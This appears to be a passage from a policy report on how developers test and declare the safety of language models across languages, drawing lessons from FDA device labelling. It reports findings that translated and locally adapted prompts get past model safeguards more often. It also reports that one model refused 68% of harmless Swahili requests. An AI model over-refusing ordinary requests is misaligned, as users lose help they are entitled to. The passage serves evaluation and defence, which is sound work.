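The 3/n bound assumes independent prompts, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add little information. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 300 prompts then carries about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it matters.

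Sending the same prompt several times shows how reliably a model handles it, but a developer needs new prompts to find the model's other weaknesses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing Llama 3.1 8B with a single run per prompt would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts, compared with the majority result of 20 runs. But *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small set of prompts caused most failures, while 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures in three runs. A declaration should therefore count prompts and answers separately. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reported four flagged prompts out of 328, with five answers to each. Kaur notes that readers can't work out from this what share of the answers was harmful.

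The bound is even less reassuring against determined users, because they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Attackers also don't pick their requests at random from the developer's test set, and a clean result on one set of prompts doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

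Kaur compared two English benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers send.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur also calculates how much evidence of safety a clean result provides. The calculation compares two possibilities, that a model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result in n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by:

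[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used English test set, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result on it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.07, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. If p is 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77, and they should favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

| What a clean result should achieve | Prompts if the rate in question is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
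|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A developer that can run 100,000 prompts can't get a factor of 2 from a clean result once the harm rate falls below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, it needs other kinds of evidence. The numbers apply to each language separately, so meeting the 5% standard for a 0.1% harm rate in 30 languages would take almost 90,000 prompts.

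Skilled attackers can provide evidence with less testing. An expert who spends a day attacking a model in Hausa, adapting each message to the last reply, might send 100 messages. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages depend on one another, but that trial can still provide a lot of evidence. In Kaur's illustration, the attack method works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful response do when testing for a 0.1% harm rate. The developer first has to establish those two percentages, partly by trying the method on a model it knows to be unsafe, and almost no developer reports doing so.

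### Gaps between languages that arise by chance

Once a developer publishes results by language, readers will compare the best with the worst. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated that comparison for a system with the same 10% error rate in every language. The table gives the average gap between the best and worst results, in percentage points.

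| Test cases per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With ten languages and 100 cases in each, chance alone would produce a gap of nine points. Bootstrapping, a common way to put an interval around such a gap by resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, its 95% intervals never included a true gap of zero and included a true gap of ten points only 64% to 76% of the time.

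Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results at random between languages many times, while keeping the number of cases in each language the same. The average gap between languages after shuffling is the gap to expect if performance is equal in all of them, and the developer can publish it beside the observed gap. They calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language where results are ten points worse than in the rest, and that detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. If related prompts come from the same template, the developer should shuffle whole templates.

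In a test of PolyGuard, a model that flags harmful text, across 11 languages, the share of implicit hate speech it missed differed by 39.3 percentage points between the best and worst languages, compared with 12.7 expected by chance. The share of harmless text it wrongly flagged differed by 12.3 points, compared with 12.6 expected. So the first gap is real, but the second is not evidence of unequal treatment. The roughly 140 examples of implicit hate in each language came from only about 20 templates, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent examples.

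All three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and they acknowledge that they have a stake in how the field defines harm. Their simulations don't depend on that definition, and anyone can rerun them.

They also want developers to report both false positives and missed harmful content. In their test, a simple keyword filter flagged no harmless messages in Hindi written in Latin letters, but it also missed all the hate speech, so its false-positive rate alone would be misleading. A chat model can have the opposite problem. If it refuses every request, its unsafe-response rate is zero, but it also refuses the harmless ones.

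### The audit of 25 language slices

Many developers use the same public test sets, so several model cards can list a language as covered on the basis of one weak slice. Onuoha and colleagues audited the slices in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent languages with low, middle and high levels of resources. They started with 21 test resources, but one only retested another's prompts, which left 20 datasets. The audit covers 25 slices, with seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

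For each slice, they filled in 31 fields, including its size, its origin, who labelled it, which harms it covered and whether anyone could download it. They checked the entries against the original paper's methods and tables, then the online repository, and then the released files. They graded every slice as having no gap or a mild, moderate or severe one in each of six areas:

- origin of the material
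- labelling, and agreement between the people who did it
- access and licensing
- types of harm covered
- reuse of the same material in several datasets
- measured quality, where one study had comparable figures for more than one of the languages

The grade for origin, for example, is best for native writing and worst for unreviewed machine translation. The grades are less reliable than the facts behind them, because one person graded each slice and the team didn't measure how closely different graders would agree.

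The datasets' origin and access got steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa. One Hausa dataset was advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that should contain them doesn't exist. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 986 prompts in each of its African languages, but the auditors found only 300 Hausa prompts in the public release.

The other areas didn't follow the same order. Only six of the 25 slices reported agreement between labellers in that language, and the lowest figures were in Swahili. One Swahili slice scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the two Hausa figures were 0.66 and 0.75. Swahili also had the most reused data. One collection of 101,014 items merges three older sets that also appear elsewhere, so a model that passes two Swahili tests may have been tested on much of the same text twice.

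The auditors' table of harm types is the most useful part for anyone reading a coverage list.

| Harm type | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Translated and adapted | Native |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
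| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

Neither African language has any native material on self-harm or sexual content. People often discuss these topics through euphemism and hints, which a translated English prompt is likely to miss. French lacks native data on misinformation, which Swahili has because researchers collected tweets about an election. A language's overall level of resources is therefore a poor guide to which harms its tests cover.

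### The Hausa slice below its own threshold

Onuoha and colleagues' clearest comparison is between Hausa policy documents, which fell below the minimum translation score of 70, and Swahili ones, which passed. The data come from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which used Google Translate to translate safety policies and matching conversations into African languages and had an AI model score the results. The Hausa conversations averaged 93.31, so the problem was with the formal policy documents rather than with Hausa in general.

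The auditors are only partly right that the substandard Hausa slice was released anyway, because Abdullahi and colleagues filtered the test data, as their tables show. They dropped every test pair in which either the policy or the conversation scored below the threshold, which cut the Hausa test set from 468 pairs to 278 and left all 435 Swahili pairs. But they scored only the test data, so the 1,656 Hausa training entries never went through this filter. They had also meant to exclude languages whose average was too low, yet they removed only Tumbuka and kept six others with average policy scores under 70, including Hausa. Igbo, which averaged 42.62, fell from 388 test pairs to 98.

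The comparison is also less controlled than the auditors suggest. The Hausa material concerns Nigeria and the Swahili material Kenya, so the software probably wasn't translating the same documents. The threshold rests on one native speaker in each of four languages, who checked 20 pairs. A "yes" under native review could mean a check like this or a full check of every prompt.

### Automated graders outside English

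Most developers can't pay people to read every answer, so they have another AI model grade the answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that did this outside English or in several languages. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the grader with people or trusted labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. In eight, they made no such comparison, and three of those eight papers graded low-resource languages. Earlier research cited in the survey found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

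Akinode and colleagues gave five models the same 50 harmful prompts and had three native speakers per language label each answer as harmful, refused or off-target. The table shows how often three AI graders agreed with the speakers' majority label.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
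| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

The newer graders did only a little better overall, and worse in Swahili. In English too, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found strong disagreements among graders about what makes an answer safe.

A grader that misses unsafe answers weakens the 3/n bound. If it misses half of them, 300 answers all graded safe support an upper bound of 2% on the unsafe rate instead of 1%.

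The off-target label matters because a model that misunderstands a request may look safe. According to the native speakers, the five models gave harmful answers to 21.6% of Amharic prompts and 29.2% of Swahili prompts. But the models refused only 15.2% of the Amharic prompts, compared with 61.6% of the Swahili ones, and most of their remaining Amharic answers were off-target.

Graders also struggle to tell such answers from safe ones. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), two AI graders labeled the same answers from a Llama model. In English, one labeled nine answers unsafe and the other eight. In Swahili, their unsafe counts were also close, at 129 and 133, but one labeled 88 answers safe and the other 111, mostly because they disagreed about which answers were invalid.

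The remedy is to have native speakers relabel a sample in each language and to publish how often they agree with the grader. Vij and colleagues planned their exercise this way and made the grader's disagreement rate one of the main measures. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) describes a similar check of 100 answers per language. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, so human labels aren't a perfect standard either.

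### Translated prompts and prompts by native speakers

Akinode and colleagues also show how much the content of a prompt can matter. They had 100 harmful English prompts translated into Swahili, and GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to them, according to the AI grader. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3%. They also adapted the prompts to African settings, for example by changing a request about cheating in online exams to one about named school exams in Uganda. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 100 adapted prompts.

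The first result was a valid bound for translated Western prompts, though it poorly predicted the result for local ones. But the rate in English also rose, from 1% to 7%, so much of the increase came from the new content rather than Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 68% of a matching set of harmless Swahili requests, so its clean result on the translated prompts partly reflects excessive caution.

Translated prompts can still reveal weaknesses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translations got past the safeguards of four open models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Translation errors may also be a smaller problem than critics fear. Reviewers for *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, checked 720 translated prompts and replaced 28. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular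 requests became for models to refuse in another language.

Even an accurately translated test can miss harms specific to the countries where the language is spoken. For example, a request about American tax fraud is still about the American tax system when translated into fluent Hausa. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that translated benchmarks keep the types of harm in their English source, and instead builds 25 subcategories of harm for each country from local institutions, platforms and laws.

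"Native" can also refer to several procedures, so a declaration should describe the steps used to produce the prompts. For one part of TukaBench, people in Nigeria wrote prompts in English, software translated them, and native speakers then corrected and localised the results. This is better than unreviewed machine translation, but it may miss prompts that a Hausa speaker would think of when writing in Hausa.

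### The minimum fields for each language

A tick needs at least seven fields behind it. This is how the invented developer could complete them for Swahili.

| Field | Entry for typed Swahili |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 harmful and 100 harmless, each from a different English original, one answer to each |
| Origin | Writers in the US and UK, then machine translation |
| Native review | One speaker from Kenya read all 300 and corrected 21 |
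| Harm types | Violence, hate, self-harm and fraud, 50 prompts each |
| Grader | AI model, named with its version; a native speaker relabelled 100 answers and agreed on 88 |
| Result | 18 of 200 unsafe (9.0%, 95% interval 5.8% to 13.8%); 10 of the 18 were about self-harm; 12 of 100 harmless requests refused |
| Date and model version | November 2026, version 2.1, through the API without product filters |

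The counts matter more than the percentages because readers can calculate both the percentages and the intervals from them. Here, the counts give a rate of 20% for self-harm, with an interval from 11% to 33%, and about 5% for the other three types combined. Developers rarely publish these counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that included the exact numbers of harmful answers and tests.

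The developer also needs a rule for when to mark a language as covered. A strict rule would require the whole 95% interval for the failure rate to be below the published limit, which here is 5%. Swahili would fail, as it did before, and Indonesian and Arabic would no longer count as covered. Arabic would miss narrowly, because 12 unsafe answers to 400 prompts give an interval up to 5.2%. About 60 more Arabic prompts with the same failure rate would bring the interval below the limit. Indonesian would need about 1,500 more because its failure rate is so close to the limit.

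## What medical device labelling shows about declared limits

Makers of drugs and medical devices were declaring the limits of their evidence long before chat models went on sale. A drug trial may leave out children, much as an AI developer's safety tests may leave out Hausa, and the drug's maker has to tell doctors about the gap. Medicine therefore offers some evidence on whether makers fill in such declarations properly, whether anyone reads them, and whether the missing tests are later done.

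Declaring limits has had mixed results. Drug makers ran many of the missing studies in children only after Congress rewarded or required such studies. Makers of AI devices often leave out results for separate patient groups. A US rule that requires something like a model card in hospital software ends on 28 December 2026, just under two years after it took effect.

### Intended use and indications for use

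The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for makers of AI devices, distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose. The indications for use are more specific and cover the disease or condition, the patients, and the place of use, such as an intensive care unit or a home.

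The guidance gives an invented example of a program that screens for "Disease X" in patients over 22 by analysing electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A positive result is a reason for more tests, not a diagnosis, and a negative result should not rule out more tests for a high-risk patient.

A medical device's labelling is all the written and graphic material that accompanies it. The labelling must let a layperson, or a licensed practitioner in the case of a prescription device, use the device safely for its intended purpose. The maker may not promote the device for other purposes, but US device law leaves doctors free to use it for them, which is called off-label use.

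The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires the instructions for use to specify the device's indications, target patients and intended users. They must also list limitations and contraindications, which are circumstances in which the device should not be used. Makers may not suggest uses beyond the stated purpose. The AI Act's rules on instructions for use follow the same pattern but leave more of the detail about particular groups to the provider's judgement.

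Drug regulators reserve the label "contraindication" for known dangers, so they use a different label for groups that nobody has studied.

### "Have not been established"

If a maker lacks substantial evidence that a drug works in children, US labelling rules require the label to state, "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." The label must also describe any specific danger the drug poses to some children, such as newborns.

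This is a required statement that evidence is missing, and it is well designed. The regulator fixes the wording, so the maker can't soften it. A lack of evidence triggers the requirement, so the maker can't avoid it by keeping quiet. The statement is also not a claim that the drug is unsafe. The invented developer could similarly write "Safety in Hausa has not been established".

The statement did little to produce the missing studies, though. It became part of the labelling rules in 1979, and in the 1990s most drug labels still lacked adequate information about children. Doctors had to treat children anyway and often guessed the dose.

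Congress first rewarded drug makers for studying their drugs in children. A 1997 law gave them six more months without generic competition if they ran the studies the FDA requested, even if the results were disappointing. The FDA also tried to require studies by regulation, but a court ruled in 2002 that it lacked the authority, which Congress then granted in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. The FDA can waive the requirement where a study would be impossible or pointless, for example because children don't get the disease. The agency has since counted more than 1,000 drug labels with new information about children.

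Judging by this history, a coverage declaration alone probably won't get developers to run safety tests in Hausa. The reward of six extra months of exclusive sales would be hard to copy, because it is worth a great deal to a drug company but nothing to a developer that replaces its model after ten weeks. A 'duty with waivers' looks more practical. Legislators could require safety tests in any language that makes up more than a certain share of a model's use, and waive the requirement for other languages. The 2002 ruling is also a warning for New York's Department of Financial Services if it ever wants to demand tests under its general powers.

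### What the FDA wants on the label of an AI device

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes what makers of AI devices should put in their labelling. Makers don't have to follow it, although they must meet the underlying labelling rules somehow. The items closest to a coverage declaration are:

- the inputs, with a list of compatible machines and instructions for preparing the data
- the test data, with their sources, study sites, sample size and the pass criteria that the maker set in advance
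- the results, all with confidence intervals
- results for important subgroups, generally by patient characteristics such as sex, age and race, by location, and by the equipment that collected the data
- all known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning

For the last item, the FDA gives the example of a device whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would want to know this when the device suggests that form as the diagnosis.

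In the guidance, the FDA asks for results broken down by equipment because a model can learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. If one scanner took all the pictures of sick patients, the model may detect that scanner. Photographs of skin cancer sometimes include a ruler, and a model can learn to detect the ruler. If the test pictures have the same flaw, the model will appear accurate. The FDA therefore wants test data that are independent of the training data, for example from different hospitals. Safety tests can have this problem too if the test prompts come from the same templates as the examples in the model's safety training.

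Another FDA warning applies directly to refusal rates. In the FDA's example, two phone apps use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease, but app A rejects more pictures as too poor to analyse. App A will probably appear more accurate, because some of the pictures it rejected were good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA recommends that makers report how many cases they dropped and recalculate the results, counting all of those cases as errors. A developer that drops off-target answers from its results should do the same.

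A new version of a medical device needs a new identifier on its label. For smaller updates, the maker can agree with the FDA beforehand on which changes it may make and how it will test them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a review of 168 AI devices from 2024, found such a plan for 28 of them (16.7%). AI developers could similarly announce in advance which filter changes require a new declaration. For example, they could commit to repeating the tests in all the listed languages whenever they retrain the filter.

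The guidance does not seem to be a priority. According to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026), a guide for the industry, the FDA had it on the B-list of its agenda, which is for documents it will finish if resources allow, and it was still a draft in May 2026.

### The sample model card

The FDA's draft includes a sample model card based on research into what non-technical readers find easy to use. Makers don't have to use this card or any other. The table lists the card's fields and the FDA's entries for Disease X. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears.

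| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the Disease X program |
|---|---|---|
| Device information | Name, version, date, model architecture | Version 1.0.1, December 2023, convolutional neural network |
| Regulatory status | Authorisation, file number | None, because only cards outside the FDA's public summary need it |
| Purpose | Intended users, intended use, indications, instructions | Health professionals screening patients over 22, alongside their own judgement |
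| Role in care | Benefits and limits, stage of care, inputs and outputs, degree of automation | Screening where heart imaging may not be available |
| Accuracy | Accuracy with 95% intervals, reproducibility | Sensitivity 84% (82.9% to 85%), specificity 83% (82.5% to 83.5%) |
| Weaknesses | Biases and failure modes, gaps in the data, limits of the tests, inputs unlike the tested ones | Tests excluded patients under 22, patients with pacemakers and recordings from other ECG machines |
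| Evidence | Trials or publications, source, type and size of the test data, how well they represent patients | Records of 25,000 patients in five US health systems |
| Risk management | Possible risks, local testing, monitoring, updates, security | A one-month trial at each new site, then an automatic check every six months |
| Development | Source, type and size of the training data | 30,000 patients in two hospital networks |

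The most useful field for a coverage declaration describes inputs that differ from those tested. An AI developer could use it to list untested languages, as well as speech, mixed languages and long conversations.

The FDA's example also uses the strict pass rule, under which the invented developer couldn't call Indonesian covered. Before the study, the maker sets a minimum sensitivity of 75%, and the lower end of the 95% interval must reach it. According to the FDA's draft, comparing only the central estimate with the minimum is generally not acceptable as the main analysis.

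The example also puts the results in plain terms. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have Disease X. The program finds 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 of the other 800. The invented developer could similarly write that its model would give harmful answers to about 90 of every 1,000 harmful requests like those in its Swahili test.

But a doctor who reads only the card sees a single sensitivity figure for all patients. The card leaves out the results by race, age, hospital and ECG machine, which are in the FDA's longer summary of the device. Model cards for chat models should avoid this omission.

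The only gap the card mentions is that just 10% of participants were under 40, so the program's performance in younger patients may be uncertain. That is still about 2,500 people in the validation study. The gap is more serious for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who made up 0.3% of participants, or about 75 people. If a fifth of them had the disease, as in the whole sample, the sensitivity for this group is based on 15 patients. If the program found 13 of those 15, the confidence interval would run from about 62% to 96%. The FDA left the subgroup intervals blank because its data are fictitious, so the card doesn't show how uncertain the results for small groups can be.

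### What device makers report in practice

*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first systematic counts of what the public summaries of AI devices report. It covers 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries of 93 devices didn't report an evaluation at more than one site, 59 didn't give the sample size, and only 17 mentioned that the maker had considered results for demographic subgroups.

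Later reviews counted different things, so comparing them can't show a trend. The review of 2024 devices looked for basic facts about who was in the tests. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of AI for radiology, looked at published validation studies. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined products approved in Japan.

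| What the researchers examined | Who was in the tests | Results for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 130 US devices, 2015 to 2020 | Not counted here | Considered for 17 (13.1%) |
| 168 US devices, 2024 | Sex for 73 (43.5%), race or ethnicity for 26 (15.5%) | Not counted here |
| 545 validation studies of radiology AI | Age, sex or race in 392 (71.9%) | In 83 (15.2%), of which 77 also gave group sizes |
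| 20 radiology products in Japan | No complete demographic information for any product | None by age, sex or ethnicity, and 3 (15.0%) by make of scanner |

In the radiology studies, researchers were almost five times as likely to describe their patients as to give results for each group. A hospital that knows 12% of the test patients were Black still doesn't know how accurate the device was for them. Similarly, a list of tested languages doesn't show the results for each language. More research doesn't necessarily help. Of the 34 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, the most heavily studied radiology product, 16 included a result for at least one subgroup.

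When manufacturers do report separate results, the differences can matter. One Japanese system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the scanner brand. None of the package inserts gave results by hospital.

The location of the tests also matters in the US. The FDA's draft warns that foreign training data can bias a model if the patients or medical practice differ from those in the US, so doctors have reason to want the study sites listed. Applicants based in North America submitted only 51.7% of the 903 AI devices the FDA had listed by August 2024, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, though a foreign company may well test its device on American patients.

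Most of these counts come from public documents, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen subgroup results that were left out of the public summaries. A missing result can therefore mean that the subgroup wasn't tested or that the result wasn't published, as it can in a model card. Doctors and patients see only the public version, so the effect on them is much the same in both cases.

Even a complete label leaves many questions unanswered. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, summarises a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* adds that a summary can give results by subgroup without making clear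 who is responsible for harm or how a patient can challenge a decision.

The AI device counts suggest that a recommendation to report results by group isn't enough. Regulators set the exact wording of the sentence about children but have left device makers considerable freedom over what to report about subgroups. A coverage law that requires "appropriate" detail about languages would probably produce equally patchy documents.

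### The rise and fall of model cards in hospital software

Developers build many predictive tools into patient record software. Some warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and others estimate the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. Nonalgorithmic's essay on health AI, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), points out that many such tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

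The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC used this wide adoption in its HTI-1 rule, which required 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool developers supplied with their software, starting in January 2025.

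The attributes cover much of what a good model card contains. They include the tool's developer and funder, its intended use and patients, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, also lists out-of-scope uses and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had to make all this available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link. They also had to manage the risks of their tools.

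In December 2025, the agency proposed to drop both requirements in a new rule, HTI-5. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, gave several reasons:

- Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes.
- No public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.
- The agency had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis tools alone, and it had found no evidence that the benefits were appearing.
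- The rule applied to certified software but not to the many other technology companies that sell similar tools.
- The requirements were a burden and discouraged innovation, and a presidential order called for the removal of barriers to AI.

The lack of evidence is a serious objection, but it is weaker than it sounds because the attributes had been available for less than a year. The agency cited no study that had looked for people using them and failed to find any. Its claim about busy clinicians came from an April 2025 letter by the association of the companies that had to write the attributes. A hospital that rejected a sepsis tool after reading its test data would also have had no particular reason to publish its decision.

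According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments on the proposal opposed removing the attributes. Some argued that the agency had the wrong readers in mind. They said a hospital's purchasing, safety and AI committees can read a model card before approving a tool, though a nurse on a night shift won't, and can later compare the tool's performance with the developer's promises.

The agency acknowledged the value of transparency but still ended the model cards in its final rule, released on 26 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers and give hospitals more choice. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's estimate of the savings. That estimate covers the whole rule, including the removal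 of 14 certification criteria, and not just the end of the model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. A large hospital can do that, but a small one has to accept standard terms, like the small company in Tampere that rents a general-purpose model.

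A coverage law for AI models could easily end the same way. Supporters could make this less likely by measuring from the start whether the declarations are used, for example by counting how often people open them and asking companies whether one had ever changed a purchase. It would also help to cover competing products equally, since the developers' complaint about uneven treatment was one of their better arguments.

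Nonalgorithmic contrasts the end of the attributes with a case in which the government checked how AI tools performed in use. WISeR, a Medicare pilot, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A label written before launch couldn't have included that result. The public knows about it only because officials kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit.

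### Whether labels change what clinicians do

Most of the evidence on whether doctors follow labels comes from drugs. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of US prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that about 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Declaring a limit therefore doesn't prevent use beyond it, even by doctors. Some off-label use is good medicine, though, especially for children, who would otherwise go without many drugs.

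Warnings have more effect, though not always the intended one. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies. When the FDA warned about a specific drug, its use often fell sharply. When the agency advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, monitoring increased only slightly and briefly, and doctors prescribed the drug less. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in other groups too.

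Something similar could happen with languages. A company that reads "Safety in Hausa has not been established" may drop Hausa rather than pay for a test, and may become wary of Swahili too. But these studies concern prominent warnings about known risks. A line about missing evidence is less alarming, and customers may ignore it.

None of this research tested labels on AI devices, but the FDA's draft suggests how to do so. Under the draft, a maker that relies on labelling to control a risk should show that users can find the information and apply it. In some cases, the maker could observe how clinicians interpret the device's output and what they do next. Developers could test a coverage declaration the same way, by giving it to people who buy AI models and asking whether they would launch a Hausa telephone service.

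### Bounded use, outside review and trained users

A medical device's label is more useful than a general-purpose model's because of differences between the products. The Disease X program does one job. It accepts ten-second recordings from four kinds of ECG machine, and if a recording fails its quality checks, it displays an error message instead of a result, which enforces part of its label. By contrast, a chat model will usually answer a request in an untested language.

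An AI developer could copy some of these labelling practices. Software can recognise most widely spoken languages, so a chat product could display a short notice when someone writes in a language without safety tests. It could also refuse to act as an agent in that language while still answering questions. For filters that block help with weapons, such a notice would have the same drawback as a public list.

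The comparison with devices is much closer for products that do one job, such as the hiring tool in Finland or a bank's chatbot in Thailand. Their sellers can describe the users, languages and inputs nearly as precisely as a device maker can. Nobody can list all the uses of the underlying model, but its developer can still list the tests.

Medical regulators now face this problem. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after sale. The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that structure in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and notes that such devices range from tools that inform patients to systems that can start clinical orders. Developers could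 use the same two questions to decide how much testing each language needs. For example, an agent that makes payments in Hausa needs more testing in that language than a chatbot that suggests recipes.

Most general-purpose models also lack outside review. An FDA reviewer who notices that a study left out older patients can ask for more data before the device goes on sale. The EU, California and New York let developers release a general-purpose model without an authority's approval. A public declaration therefore matters more for AI models than for devices, because outsiders may be the only people who notice a gap in the testing. It is also less reliable, because nobody has checked it.

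A device label can assume that its reader knows what sensitivity means, yet even doctors don't want to rely on their own assessment of AI. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If hospitals feel unable to judge a tool, someone typing a question at home is unlikely to manage it.

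The FDA's draft recommends separate material, at a suitable reading level, for devices that patients operate themselves. A chat developer would also need to write the notice in the language concerned, because a Hausa speaker who can't read English couldn't learn from an English model card that nobody had tested Hausa.
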